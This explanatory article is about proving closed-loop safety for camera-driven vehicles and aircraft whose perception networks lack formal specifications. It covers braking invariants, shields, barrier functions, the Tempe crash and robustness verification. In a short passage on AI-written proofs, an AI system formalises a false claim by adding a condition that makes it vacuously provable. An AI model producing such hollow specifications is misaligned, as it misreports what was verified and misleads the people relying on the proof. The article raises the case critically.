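# Closed-loop safety guarantees when learned perception has no formal specification

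## What does a safety proof for a control loop assume about what the controller sees?

A closed-loop control system acts on the world, senses the result and acts again. Cruise control, aircraft autopilots and warehouse robots all work this way. For some of these machines, engineers can go beyond testing by writing a mathematical model of the machine and proving that, as long as the model holds, the machine never reaches a dangerous condition. The techniques come from control theory and formal verification. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves that programs and devices meet a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what they must do.

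A safety proof for a control loop usually assumes that the controller knows where things are. In a car or aircraft that steers by camera, this information comes from a neural network, a program that has learned from example images to turn a new image into a distance, a position or a label such as "pedestrian". The safety proof therefore assumes that the network's output is correct, but nobody can prove this because there is no mathematical definition of the images that show a pedestrian. Researchers have proposed various substitutes for this definition. To judge them, we need to know which step of the proof depends on it, and the example of a single car braking for a single obstacle is enough to show this.

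### The parts of the loop

Suppose a car has to brake by itself as it approaches a stationary obstacle. Seshia, Desai and colleagues use this kind of automatic emergency braking system as their example in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. The plant is the physical thing under control, here the car with its brakes on the road. The perception module consists of a camera, which takes an image of the scene ahead, and a neural network, which estimates the distance to the obstacle from that image. The controller is the program that receives the estimate and sets how hard the car brakes. Braking changes the car's speed and position, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats.

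The state, written x, is the set of quantities that decide safety. For this car it consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write one trip around such a loop as a single equation. With the camera and the network merged into one function h, it becomes

x' = f(x, g(h(x, e)))

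In the equation, the perception module h takes the true state x, or ground truth, and e, which stands for everything else that affects the image, such as light, weather and the look of the road surface. It returns h(x, e), an estimate of the state. The controller g receives only this estimate and turns it into an action. The function f, which describes the physics, takes the true state and the action and gives x', the state one time step later.

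Hsieh and colleagues keep e fixed throughout a run. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses the same loop but draws a new e at random at every step, from an unknown distribution. A fixed e suits the angle of the sun, which hardly changes while a car brakes, while a random e suits spray or passing glare. In both versions f and g are known functions, and the difficulty is in h. Hsieh and colleagues even say it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the camera's part of the loop, because nobody can list all the conditions that influence an image or say exactly how they do so.

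### The requirement and the invariant

What must the car do? Seshia and colleagues write the requirement for the whole system in one line:

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

AV is the autonomous vehicle, x_AV and x_env are the positions of the vehicle and a nearby object, Δ is a minimum distance that the designer chooses, and G means "at every moment". The formula requires the vehicle to be more than Δ away from the objects around it whenever it is moving. The notation is signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Other machines have requirements just as short. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft that taxis by camera and must never be more than a fixed number of metres to the side of the centreline.

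A safety requirement that must hold at every moment covers infinitely many moments, so a proof cannot check them one at a time. Proofs usually rely instead on an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, which is to show that every starting state is in the set and that any single step from a state in the set ends in the set. By induction, the system then stays in the set for any number of steps.

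Choosing the set takes most of the skill. An invariant set must exclude both crashes and the states from which a crash is unavoidable. The set of all states in which the car has not yet hit anything is not invariant, because it includes a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a wall one metre away, which will leave the set at the next step whatever the controller decides.

### The proof with perfect perception

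Let the car travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), let its brakes slow it by 6 m/s every second, and let 0.2 seconds pass between one decision of the controller and the next. Braking from speed v with strength B takes a distance of v²/(2B), which here is 225/12 = 18.75 m. In the 0.2 seconds before the next decision the car covers another 3 m. It therefore needs 21.75 m. (The sum takes Δ as zero; any required gap is simply added on top.)

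The controller therefore compares the distance with v²/(2B) + 0.2v every 0.2 seconds. If the distance is greater, the car may hold its speed until the next decision; otherwise it brakes fully. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general condition that covers any choice of acceleration. With zero acceleration and no perception error, that condition yields the same 21.75 m.

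The proof uses the margin m = d − v²/(2B), which is the distance that would be left if the car braked fully from now on. The invariant is the set of states where m > 0, and the car starts inside it. Each step then falls under one of two cases.

- **The car holds its speed.** The rule allows this only when d is greater than v²/(2B) + 0.2v, in other words when m is greater than 0.2v. During the step the car covers 0.2v, so m shrinks by exactly that amount and stays above zero.
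- **The car brakes.** Every metre that it covers under full braking also shortens its remaining braking distance by a metre. The margin does not change, so it stays above zero.

Since the braking distance is never negative, a positive margin means a positive distance to the obstacle, so the car never reaches it. For example, a car 24 m from the obstacle is allowed to hold its speed. At the next decision it is 21 m away and brakes, and full braking from there stops it 2.25 m short of the obstacle.

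Real brakes do not deliver exactly 6 m/s², but the argument still holds if 6 is the weakest braking the car can produce, because stronger braking only enlarges the margin. Astorga and colleagues likewise point out that a model allowing the vehicle to skid by up to some amount covers wet roads without describing how wet they are. Proofs of this type also scale beyond toy cases. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, for robots that steer among stationary and moving obstacles. They left speed limits and braking strengths as symbols, so one proof covers all values. They also noted that a proof can rule out errors in the model but cannot show that the model is realistic.

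The proof relies on the true distance in the first case, where the car does not yet brake. The controller has found that its distance estimate exceeds 21.75 m. The proof then subtracts 3 m from the *actual* distance and concludes that more than 18.75 m remain. This is valid only if the estimate equals the actual distance, that is, if h(x, e) = x for every state and in every kind of light and weather. The literature calls this assumption perfect perception. The braking case does not need it, because full braking preserves the margin whatever the reason for braking. But if the estimate is too long when the car decides not to brake yet, the proof's conclusion no longer follows.

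The general theory makes the same assumption. Astorga and colleagues prove that a controller that is safe with a model of its surroundings is also safe in any real surroundings the model can imitate. The first condition in their definition of imitation is that the model and the world give the controller identical values for whatever it perceives.

### Shields and barrier functions

The controller in this example is a rule that fits in two sentences. Many newer controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and learns to favour the actions that earn more. The result is often a neural network, whose decisions are impossible to check case by case. Work on safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a small component that can be formally verified and can overrule the learned controller.

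One such component is a shield, which blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places the shield either before the learned controller, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. The paper's running example is a 100-litre hot water tank. When the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, possibly with nothing flowing out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres before it can be closed again. The shield therefore prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, even though a level of 94 litres is itself allowed.

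The article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how a computer finds such limits. The computer starts with the unsafe states and works backward, adding every state from which the surroundings could force the system into an unsafe one whatever the controller does. Once no more states can be added, those left out form an invariant, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system inside it. The braking car's rule with the 21.75 m threshold is already a shield, because it lets a learned controller hold 15 m/s above that distance and requires braking below it.

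A control barrier function does a similar job for quantities that change smoothly. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside, and it limits how fast that number may fall, with a stricter limit closer to zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) reviews the main result, which is that a system with such a function can always be kept safe by staying within the limit.

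The margin m can serve as a barrier function for the car if we ignore the 0.2-second delay. One possible rule is that m may fall by at most m metres per second. At 15 m/s and 33.75 m from the obstacle, m is 15, and the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it must brake with at least 3 m/s² at 26.25 m and with the full 6 m/s² at 18.75 m. A safety filter applies this limit to whatever the learned controller requests. The filter in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) picks the safe action nearest to the requested one, so it leaves safe requests unchanged. Engineers can also apply a filter during training, as Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did in *CBF-RL* with a controller for a humanoid robot, which then ran without the filter.

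The limit of 3 m/s² depends on m, which depends on the true distance. Shields and barrier functions normally depend on the true state in the same way. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) call the ordinary kind of shield a "perfect-perception shield", a table that lists the permitted actions for each true state. Dean and colleagues note that enforcing the barrier condition requires exact knowledge of the state. Yun and Azizan point out in *ATOM-CBF* (2025) that an action computed from the estimated state, with no allowance for estimation error, can violate the safety constraint.

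A float gauge may measure the true water level in a tank closely enough. For camera-driven machines, researchers have often obtained the true state by working in simulation. Hunt and colleagues observe that earlier methods for reinforcement learning under formal constraints could take the positions of objects straight from the simulator's memory. A machine on a real road has no such source. A recent paper on robot navigation, *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), calls a barrier function with access to the state "privileged" and uses it as a teacher for a second filter, which receives only camera images and so has less information. With a shield, the engineer doesn't have to trust the learned controller, but must still trust the perception module.

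### Two requirements, one of them unwritten

The natural next step would be to write a specification for the perception module, prove that the network meets it, and combine this proof with the one about braking, as with any other component. The one-line specification for the whole car refers to positions, a distance and whether the vehicle is moving, all of which are in the physical model. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, points out that it does not mention the neural network's inputs or outputs.

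A specification for the perception network would have to refer to images. It would read something like "for every image that shows an obstacle at distance d, the output is d". The first half of that statement is hard to formalize because an image is a grid of pixel values, and no formula picks out the grids that show an obstacle. Seshia asks, "How do you specify 'a car'?" Hsieh and colleagues similarly note that a lane is hard to define in terms of pixel brightness, even though the requirement to stay inside it is fairly obvious. Astorga and colleagues conclude that established methods can prove the machine is safe if its perception is good enough, but that this condition has no formal proof because there is no formal statement of which images correspond to which ground truth.

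## Why is there no mathematical specification for detecting a pedestrian or a runway?

The rough specification given above for the car's perception network becomes more precise once we split the function h into its two parts. The camera c turns the true state x and the surrounding conditions e into an image i = c(x, e), and the network N turns that image into an estimate N(i). The specification then reads:

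for every state x and every image i: if i can show x, then N(i) is in OK(x)

Here "i can show x" means that in state x, some conditions e would make the camera produce the image i. OK(x) is the set of acceptable outputs for that state, for example all distances within half a metre of the true one. To prove the statement about a real network, an engineer has to define both mathematically. Engineers can define OK(x) for a runway but not which images can show x, and they have trouble defining either for a pedestrian.

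### Which images show a runway?

Few outdoor objects are as well defined as a runway. It is a long, nearly flat rectangle, and surveyors have measured its position, length, width and direction. If we know where the aircraft's camera is and which way it points, we can calculate where each runway corner appears in the image. In the simplest camera model, an object of width w at distance Z appears f·w/Z pixels wide, where f is a constant of the lens and sensor. With f = 1,000 pixels, the near end of a runway 45 m wide appears 30 pixels wide from 1,500 m away and 90 pixels wide from 500 m. An engineer can therefore define the correct output exactly and measure the network's error against it.

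But geometry alone does not determine a pixel's brightness, which also depends on wet asphalt, tyre marks, snow, faded paint, low sun and dirt on the lens. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256^10,000 possible values, a number with about 24,000 digits. Only a tiny fraction of these images could come from a camera facing a given runway, and, as with the car's obstacle, no formula identifies them. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty for roads in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. They write that an engineer can describe an intersection by its lanes, signs, traffic lights and weather, but that the pixel combinations are practically infinite and detailed specification becomes impossible.

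Even in a complete list of possible images, some would have no single correct output. In thick fog, the camera may produce the same grey image at 500 m and at 1,500 m from the runway. No single output is right for both distances, so no network could meet a specification that includes such fog. The specification has to exclude conditions in which the image doesn't determine the correct output. Engineers usually do this with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions, such as light, weather and place, in which a system is meant to work. Abrecht and colleagues point out that such a description can only be coarse and approximate. "No heavy fog" is a sensible condition for a pilot or a driver, but it doesn't translate into a set of pixel grids.

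### Why nobody can just write the rule

The difficulty comes from the task, not from the use of a neural network. Seshia and colleagues mention networks that learn ordinary programming tasks, such as sorting a list, for which a complete, traditional specification is available. The output must contain the same items as the input, in order. This specification is much simpler than most sorting programs, and anyone can check an output against it without knowing how the program works. But for a task that mimics human perception, Seshia and colleagues judge a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write.

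Specifying pedestrian detection mathematically seems to require a formula that decides, for every image, whether it shows a pedestrian. Nobody has found one, which is why engineers train networks. Such a formula would already do the network's job, and if it ran fast enough, engineers could install it in the car and skip the training. A second network could serve as the specification, but a proof would then show only that the two networks agree, and both might be wrong about the same image.

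For this reason, Astorga and colleagues propose extensive testing with images from the field and artificial images of rare events, instead of trying to prove conformance. Conformance means that the real perception module always stays within its perception contract, a set of limits on its errors.

### What counts as a pedestrian?

The correct output for pedestrian detection is also unclear. In 2012, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues wrote in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that it is impossible to describe all existing objects and their classes. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki developed the point for pedestrians in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). They cite evidence that rules, meaning necessary and sufficient conditions, can capture human categories only in part, and that people also need examples to learn them. A triangle can be defined by such a rule,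 since a figure is a triangle if and only if it is closed and has three straight sides.

Defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" gives poor answers in many ordinary street scenes. A wheelchair user is not on foot, though a car should presumably treat her as a pedestrian. Someone pushing a bicycle is on foot but may get on it at any moment. A man behind a shop window is on foot but cannot walk into the road, while a man behind the glass of a bus shelter can do so within a second. A life-size figure on a poster isn't a person, yet in a single image it can look exactly like one. New cases also turn up after the engineers have finished their list. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody had foreseen and many data sets do not contain. A network trained without them would generally label the rider a pedestrian.

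A designer could settle such cases with explicit rules, for instance that people who push bicycles count as pedestrians. This is worth doing because it removes contradictions from the labels. But the rules only cover cases that somebody has thought of, and the designer still cannot write the other half of the specification, which would define which pixel grids show a person pushing a bicycle.

These arguments do not prove that perception functions cannot be specified. Salay and colleagues write that such functions "may be inherently unspecifiable", and Seshia and colleagues are similarly cautious. They argue from what is known about human categories and from the lack of any serious candidate for a definition. The argument for runways is narrower, because the concept is clear enough but the images vary too much to specify.

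### Examples in place of a rule

In place of the missing rule, engineers use a training set, which is a large collection of images that people have labelled with the correct answers. Spanfelner and colleagues examined how this substitution affects the use of ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics and software of cars. Under the standard, engineers refine safety goals step by step into detailed requirements and verify each step against the one before. This works well for anti-lock brakes because engineers can derive a complete specification from a physical model.

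Engineers building a camera-based system may have thousands of hours of labelled driving recordings. Spanfelner and colleagues note that even these cover a very small part of all possible driving situations and specify nothing about images outside the collection. If the data are the specification, a program that handles the recorded examples correctly is, in their words, "basically correct", whatever it does on new images.

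The paper illustrates the danger with a straight line fitted to measurements from a sine curve. The line can match the measurements closely and still be the wrong kind of function. Between 0 and 0.3, the line y = x never differs from the sine of x by more than 0.005, but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the sine is 0.14. The usual software tests don't reveal such a mistake. An engineer who tests every artificial neuron in a network will learn only that, as the paper puts it, "neurons behave like neurons".

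Written rules can be wrong too. The same paper describes a case that went to court, in which the designers of an airbag had defined an accident as an acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction. A pothole produced the same acceleration, so the airbag opened and caused an accident. The program met its specification, but the specification was bad. Still, engineers can study a written rule before they build anything and estimate where it will fail. With a training set, they have no rule to study until the network has learned one, and that rule is spread across the network's internal numbers in a form that people can hardly read.

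Salay and colleagues add that a training set may not be representative, and that dangerous situations are often rarer in it than harmless ones. They do see some room for specifying the component as a whole and its training data. "Identify pedestrians" is a complete requirement for the whole component, and engineers can trace it to the accidents it should prevent. Engineers can also specify what the data must contain and check the collected data against that specification. This check verifies the data set but doesn't establish what the network will do with an image outside it.

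### The crash in Tempe

The braking car in the earlier example needs only the distance to a stationary obstacle, whatever the obstacle is. With moving objects, the car also has to predict where they will go, and the category "pedestrian" helps because people, bicycles and cars move differently. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the danger of basing predictions on labels when a person does not fit them.

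On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of that kind of object. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

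| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately along that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
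| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away and travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so it needed about 42 m to stop. But each time it changed the pedestrian's label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified her steady movement across the road. When it detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop within its braking limits. It then withheld braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

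The label "pedestrian" does not appear in the timeline. The NTSB traces this to a design that did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. However, it found that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator in the driver's seat was looking at her phone and failed to watch the road. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed.

Part of the software's fault had nothing to do with the definition of a pedestrian. Somebody could have written an ordinary requirement that the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and Uber's engineers made this change after the crash. Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence that pedestrians cannot be specified, and better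 evidence of how engineers learn about gaps when they have a list of categories and a set of examples but no specification to check them against. They repaired this gap after a person had died, and the repair gave them no way to count the gaps that remained.

### Rules that cover part of the task

Salay and colleagues recommend partial specifications for perception wherever possible. Their example is that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 m) tall. Engineers can build this rule into the training or check it afterwards. With the camera from the runway example, an object 300 pixels tall at a distance of 20 m would be 6 m tall, so a network that classifies it as a pedestrian is wrong. The object may be a lamp post or a figure on a billboard.

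The rule therefore removes some false alarms. This has real value, since the fear of false alarms was the reason for the one-second delay in Tempe. But it does nothing about a missed detection, where a person is present and the perception module reports nothing. A network that never reported a pedestrian would satisfy the height rule perfectly. The rule is a necessary condition, one that every pedestrian should meet, and a necessary condition can only reject candidates that the network has already put forward. (Even this one has exceptions. A street performer on tall stilts breaks it, and the filter would then turn a correct detection into a missed one.)

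To exclude missed detections, engineers would need rules that specify when the network *must* report a person. Seshia and colleagues suggest one partial rule of this kind, which requires the answer to "is there a car in this image?" to stay the same when the car is shifted or resized. A network that finds the car in one image must then find it in every altered version, but a network that misses the car in all of them also complies. Requiring robustness to small pixel changes leaves the same gap. Requiring the network to do as well as human viewers avoids the gap, but only by using people's answers in place of a definition.

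Salay and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 can require conventional programming where engineers can specify a function fully. For perception, they argue, the standard should relax the demand for a complete specification and require other protection, such as several pedestrian recognizers trained on different datasets, whose disagreement would indicate a possible failure. They also suggest restricting the learned component to behaviour already known to be safe, much as a shield does.

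### Software proofs written by AI

Until recently, formal proofs about software took so much work that there was good reason not to expect many of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model Claude, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. This raises the question of whether AI could also prove that a network detects pedestrians.

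EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about software libraries that already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of these tests into a mathematical property: for any input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a separate proof checker, Rocq, confirmed them. The proofs apply to 239 entry points, within a model of the processor and the operating system.

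Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". The property "the program doesn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes" is easy to state precisely because it treats all those inputs alike, and nobody has to know what they mean. For a program that opens image files, a proof of this property would cover every image under that size, including every image of a pedestrian, but it would show only that the program doesn't crash on them, not whether anyone is in the picture.

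AI can write specifications as well as proofs, but experience with ordinary software suggests caution about using it to supply the missing property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the model. In one test they describe, an AI system had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement can never fail and became provable. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives an even simpler case, a property defined so that every whole number has it. It explains that a vacuous specification like this can pass both a proof checker and a further check that the proof refers to the specification.

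A mathematician who reads the formal statement about 3^x can spot the added condition because she knows what the statement was supposed to mean. A reader could not check a formula that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels the same way. The formula would probably be as long and opaque as the network itself, and the only way to check it against the human category would be to try it on images and ask people whether they agreed with the results, which is how engineers already test networks.

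## Which properties of a vision network can be proved, and do they make the loop safe?

Nobody can define the set of images that show a pedestrian, but it is easy to define the set of images that differ only slightly from one photograph. Most proofs about vision networks show that the network's answer stays the same, or nearly the same, for every image in a set of this second kind. Such a proof rules out a real type of failure, but it doesn't make a braking car safe, because the network may give the same wrong answer for all of those images. Researchers have since tried richer properties that catch more errors, but a network that never reports a pedestrian can still satisfy most of these properties.

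### Local robustness and how a verifier proves it

The basic property is local robustness. Let i₀ be a photograph and ε a small number. The network N is locally robust at i₀ if

for every image i with |i − i₀| ≤ ε: N(i) = N(i₀)

The distance |i − i₀| is often the largest change in any single pixel. If ε is two brightness levels, each pixel may become up to two levels lighter or darker, independently of the others. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu also define a weaker property, targeted robustness, which rules out only one particular wrong answer. For a car, it might allow the network to confuse a pedestrian with a cyclist but never with an empty road.

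Interest in these properties comes from adversarial perturbations, which are image changes too small for a person to notice that alter a network's answer. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) was an early attempt to verify that no such change exists for a given image. Testing cannot establish this because a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 5^10,000 variants in which each pixel differs by at most two brightness levels. Verifiers therefore calculate with ranges of pixel values instead of single images.

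Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, and each may change by up to 0.12. A tiny network computes

a = max(0, p − q)
b = max(0, p + q − 0.5)
s = b − a

and reports an obstacle if s is positive. For the original image s is 0.3, so it reports one. Over the whole set, p lies between 0.48 and 0.72 and q between 0.28 and 0.52. It follows that a lies between 0 and 0.44 and b between 0.26 and 0.74. The simplest method subtracts the highest a from the lowest b, finds only that s is at least −0.18, and fails to prove anything. That bound is too pessimistic because no image in the set produces the highest a and the lowest b together.

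A better verifier tracks how a and b depend on the pixels, and splits the problem into cases where a formula changes. If p is at least q, then s = (p + q − 0.5) − (p − q) = 2q − 0.5, which is at least 0.06. If p is less than q, then a is zero and s equals b, which is at least 0.26. Since s is positive in both cases, the network reports an obstacle for every image in the set.

Verifiers for real networks do this across many layers. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the field's 2026 competition, passes linear bounds from layer to layer on a graphics processor and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds its numbers, so a result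 very close to the limit can come out differently.

### A robust network that misses a pedestrian

Suppose the camera of the braking car photographs a pedestrian in dark clothes 20 m ahead, and the network reports a clear road. A verifier may well prove that the network is locally robust at this photograph, which means that it also reports a clear road for every slightly altered version. At 15 m/s the car should have started braking when the pedestrian was 21.75 m away, but it holds its speed, and the proof guarantees only that slight camera noise won't correct the mistake.

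A network that reports a clear road for every image is locally robust at every photograph and for every ε. Only a network that always gives the same answer can achieve this.

Engineers can avoid the problem by running the verifier only on photographs that the network classifies correctly. The proof then shows that the network also classifies every slightly altered version correctly, since changes this small don't alter what the photograph shows. This is useful evidence against failures caused by sensor noise or deliberate tampering with pixels. However, Grese and Pasareanu note that such guarantees cover only small regions around individual points. The car's next image will almost certainly fall outside those regions, because by the next decision the car has moved 3 m, the outlines have shifted, and pixels along them may have changed from dark to bright.

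### Object detectors

A classifier gives one label for a whole image, but a car or aircraft also has to know where objects are. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. In *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) extended local robustness to these networks. They count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. Most verifiers cannot handle division, so they rewrote the condition as "shared area minus 0.5 times total area is greater than zero" and added it to the network as extra layers. This allowed an existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, to check it.

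Their largest network finds runways in images of 224 by 224 pixels and has about 17 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Of the 680 queries about this network in one comparison, the verifier proved 135 robust, found counterexamples for 259 and left 286 undecided. Not all the counterexamples point to fragility, because the detector's average overlap on unaltered images was only 0.52 and many of its boxes were probably close to failing already.

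The results depend heavily on the threshold. For a network that finds traffic signs, at one perturbation size, the number of counterexamples among 100 images rose from 4 to 28 and then 58 as the threshold increased from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 is loose for an aircraft. With the runway and camera from the earlier example, the near end of the runway is 90 pixels wide at 500 m. A box of the right size shifted sideways by just under 30 pixels, or 15 m at that distance, still passes. So does a box of the right height but only slightly more than half the right width. A controller that calculated distance from that width would place the runway nearly 1,000 m away.

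The proofs also assume one object and exactly one box per image, so they don't cover the case in which the network reports nothing. Street scenes contain many objects, and detectors for them usually need a further step to filter out surplus boxes. Elboher and colleagues left that step for later work. *LipSSD* (2026) describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detection models.

### Keypoints with a joint limit

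Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, derived the allowed error from what the task requires instead of using a conventional overlap threshold. Their network locates 23 landmarks, or keypoints, on a parked aircraft, and a second program uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. They limited the error in this final result to 10 degrees for each rotation and 4, 4 and 20 m for the three directions of position, and from these limits derived the errors that the keypoints may have *together*. Earlier methods limited each keypoint's error separately, which rejects many harmless combinations of errors.

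For each keypoint, the network produces a grid of scores, and the highest score marks the keypoint's location. The verifier calculates a set that contains every grid the network could produce from the allowed images. A solver then searches this set for grids whose marked locations break the joint limit. Finding none proves the network robust. If the solver finds some, the result is unknown, because the set may also contain grids that no allowed image produces.

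The allowed images are more realistic than pixel noise. Luo and Liu pasted people or vehicles into copies of a photograph and allowed every blend of the original with up to four such copies. This is a step towards semantic robustness, which is robustness to changes that are meaningful to people, such as a passer-by or a change of light. The table gives some of the results, where "passed tests" means that 100 random blends all stayed within the limit.

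| Tolerance | One copy, object beside the aircraft: passed tests | One copy, object beside the aircraft: proved | Four copies, objects overlapping the aircraft: proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | 200 of 200 | 199 of 200 | 65 of 126 |
| half | 198 of 198 | 196 of 198 | 59 of 126 |
| one fifth | 190 of 190 | 136 of 190 | 24 of 115 |
| one tenth | 86 of 97 | 10 of 97 | 1 of 53 |

An earlier method that checked each keypoint separately proved 95 of 200 cases in the first row and none in the second. The new method is clearly better, but it proves far fewer cases at tolerances of 40 cm sideways and 2 m in depth, which a machine close to the aircraft might well need. The network is also small, with about 657,000 parameters and images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

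This property is the most useful to a control loop of the robustness properties described so far, because it limits the error relative to the ground truth in metres and degrees. But the proof covers only a narrow set of images. Blending a photograph of a person with the same photograph without her produces a half-transparent person, so the proof doesn't cover a scene where she stands one step to the left. The brightness and contrast tests were even narrower, changing brightness by at most two levels out of 255 and contrast by at most 1%.

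### Requirements taken from human viewers

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) determines by experiment how large a change a network should tolerate. Its principle is that a change that doesn't affect a human's decision shouldn't affect the network's either.

To compare frost, blur and noise on one scale, they defined a measure of visual change from 0 to 1. It equals 1 minus visual information fidelity, an existing score that estimates how much of the original image's information remains. The measure is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image.

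About 2,000 people then saw original and altered images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. For every type of change, the researchers looked for the point at which people's performance dropped significantly. With artificial frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84, and the consistency of their answers up to 0.91. This gives two requirements for a network:

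- Up to a visual change of 0.84, its accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
- Up to 0.91, it must keep its original answers at least as often as it does for barely altered images. This can be checked without labels.

On a data set of smaller, blurrier images, both frost thresholds were 0.61, so the experiment has to be repeated for each type of image.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues checked satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence, but the check was extremely strict. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, scored 99.53% on clean images and 99.08% on noisy ones. Because the confidence margin was about one percentage point, ResNet50 would have needed more than 100% on the noisy images to pass. The drops in score from clean to noisy images are more informative than the pass/fail results. They were about half a point or less for the networks tested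 on the sharper images, but reached 8 points for one network on the blurrier ones.

These requirements give engineers a justified range of image changes to test, including changes much larger than the invisible ones that local robustness covers. But Hu and colleagues checked the requirements on samples of images and did not prove that they hold for a whole set. The requirements also compare the network only with its own performance on clean images. A network that always answers "no car" meets both requirements, because its accuracy and its answers are the same with and without frost.

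### Learning the missing condition

VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, expresses properties of a network's inputs and outputs (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). A camera network's inputs are pixel values, so an engineer cannot directly write a condition such as "if the road bends to the right".

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues worked with an Audi network that turns camera images into the next point and direction for a car to follow. They trained a small extra network, called a characteriser, to recognise the condition that the road bends to the right. People labelled images for this condition, and the characteriser learned to predict the label from the values in one of the Audi network's last layers. A verifier then searched for values in this layer that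 make the characteriser output "bends right" while the Audi network suggests steering far to the left.

This search covers only the last few layers, so it doesn't have to handle millions of pixels. But it requires the possible range of each value in the layer where it starts. Cheng and colleagues used the ranges observed on training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, and proposed a monitor that warns if a value leaves its range while the car is driving.

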